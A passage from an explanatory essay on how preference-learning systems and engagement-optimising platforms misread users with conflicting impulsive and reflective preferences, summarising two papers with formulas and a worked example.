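A system that learns preferences from behaviour has to assume something about whether short-sightedness is a mistake or part of what a person wants, even if its designers never discuss it. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* simulates a dieter with two sets of preferences. Her impulsive side, system 1, values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. Her reflective side, system 2, values them at −1 and 1, but incurs a penalty for overruling the impulse. When she starts close to the doughnut, she eats it. A standard method that assumes a single rational planner therefore infers that she likes doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the true discount rates.

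An assistant relying on this inference would give her a doughnut rather than nothing, which makes her worse off by system 2's preferences. A method that correctly models both systems infers that only system 1 likes doughnuts. But this is an improvement only if system 2's preferences are the person's true ones, which the paper openly assumes.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar idea to online platforms. A user looks at items one at a time, and each takes time that would be worth W to her elsewhere. Items are worth v̄ on average to system 2 until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Each item also has probability p of appealing to system 1, which then goes on to the next without considering whether to leave, even if system 2 has had enough. Kleinberg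 and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". System 1 reacts only to the item in front of it, but system 2 foresees this and visits the platform only if the whole session is worth it.

The session has two phases, one in which system 2 wants to be there and one in which system 1 keeps her there. Adding them up gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

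and if the benefit would be negative, she stays away. Suppose v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and the platform makes its content more and more moreish.

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform measured only session lengths, its results would seem to keep improving until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness changes, the content that keeps the user longest leaves her with no benefit. The platform in their model aims only to benefit her, and it infers what she wants from her behaviour.

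Long sessions aren't always bad. With p = 0 and q = 5/6, she also looks at six items on average, and the benefit is 12. If more moreish content is also better, a moderate amount of it can be best for her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best available, it differs from the best content in one of two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it is less valuable per item but slower to satisfy her, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising session length is nearly best for her.

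A platform needs other evidence to tell which situation it is in. It could survey people after sessions of different lengths. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, users benefit most from sessions of two items, and sessions of eight or more leave them worse off than not visiting. The platform could also insert a break and see whether people leave. Like the sign at the fork, a break gives system 2 a chance to decide, and it is only a small inconvenience to someone who wants to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, because regretted time is also zero for a user who never visits.

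The model is theoretical and uses no data. It assumes that users don't form habits or change their tastes, and that the content stays the same on average throughout a session. These simplifications matter less here than the decision to count only system 2's preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues adopt as a point of view rather than derive from behaviour. If the user's enjoyment of one more video is also part of what she wants, the six-item session with a benefit of 0 was worth something to her, but a platform couldn't tell how much even if it knew p and q exactly.
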